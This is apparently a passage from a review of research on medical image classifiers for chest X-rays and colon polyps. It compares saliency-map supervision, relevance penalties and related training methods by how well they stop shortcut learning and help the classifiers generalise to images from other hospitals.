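The penalty on relevance maps stopped the shapes from influencing the classifier, but supervising Grad-CAM maps barely helped. Bassi and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM supervision can produce maps that don't highlight the background even though it still influences the output.

Their tests on X-rays from outside sources show that testing only on images from the training sources can favour the classifier that generalises worse. For tuberculosis, the classifier trained on labels alone had an F1 score above 0.98 on images from the training sources, slightly higher than the 0.97 of the classifier trained with the relevance penalty. On images from other sources, the classifier trained on labels alone scored 0.57, and the one trained with the penalty scored 0.74.

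Better saliency maps do not always come with better generalisation. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays, with 90% of the positive images taken from one direction. In the test set, most positive images were taken from the other direction, so a classifier that relied on direction would usually be wrong. The table gives each classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above images without it (0.5 is chance).

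| Training | AUC with the shortcut reversed | IoU with the marked region | AUC when trained and tested without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Penalty on the map | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on internal features | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The penalty on internal features (third row) trains the network to respond the same way to an image and to a copy whose pixels outside the marked region have been shuffled. It protected best against the shortcut but gave the lowest IoU. The map penalty gave the highest IoU, but its classifier did no better than chance. In another task, where the shortcut was the hospital, both penalties improved IoU and AUC. Viviano and colleagues add that none of their methods is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the marked region.

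*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a similar result with shortcuts planted in small synthetic pictures. Penalising the saliency map increased the share of it that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut's help by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the pictures that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This training worked best when the shortcut was elsewhere in the picture, such as a coloured square in the corner, and less well when it was a colour cast over the whole picture.

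Neither polyp study includes a comparable test. Carlini and colleagues used only the SUN dataset, and Guo used images from one hospital. A suitable test would be to train the same network several times with supervision and several times without, then compare the resulting networks on polyps from hospitals that supplied no training images. If the supervised networks lost less accuracy on these polyps, that would suggest they rely less on cues specific to the original hospital.

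Images edited to add tubes or recolour dye could show which of these cues a network relies on less after supervision. If supervision works, the edits should change fewer of the supervised network's predictions than of an unsupervised network's. For dye, the result may depend on the marks used in training. A box drawn around a dyed polyp includes the dye, so a penalty based on the box does not discourage the network from using it. An outline drawn under the PolypGen rules excludes the dyed part, so a penalty based on that outline would discourage its use.
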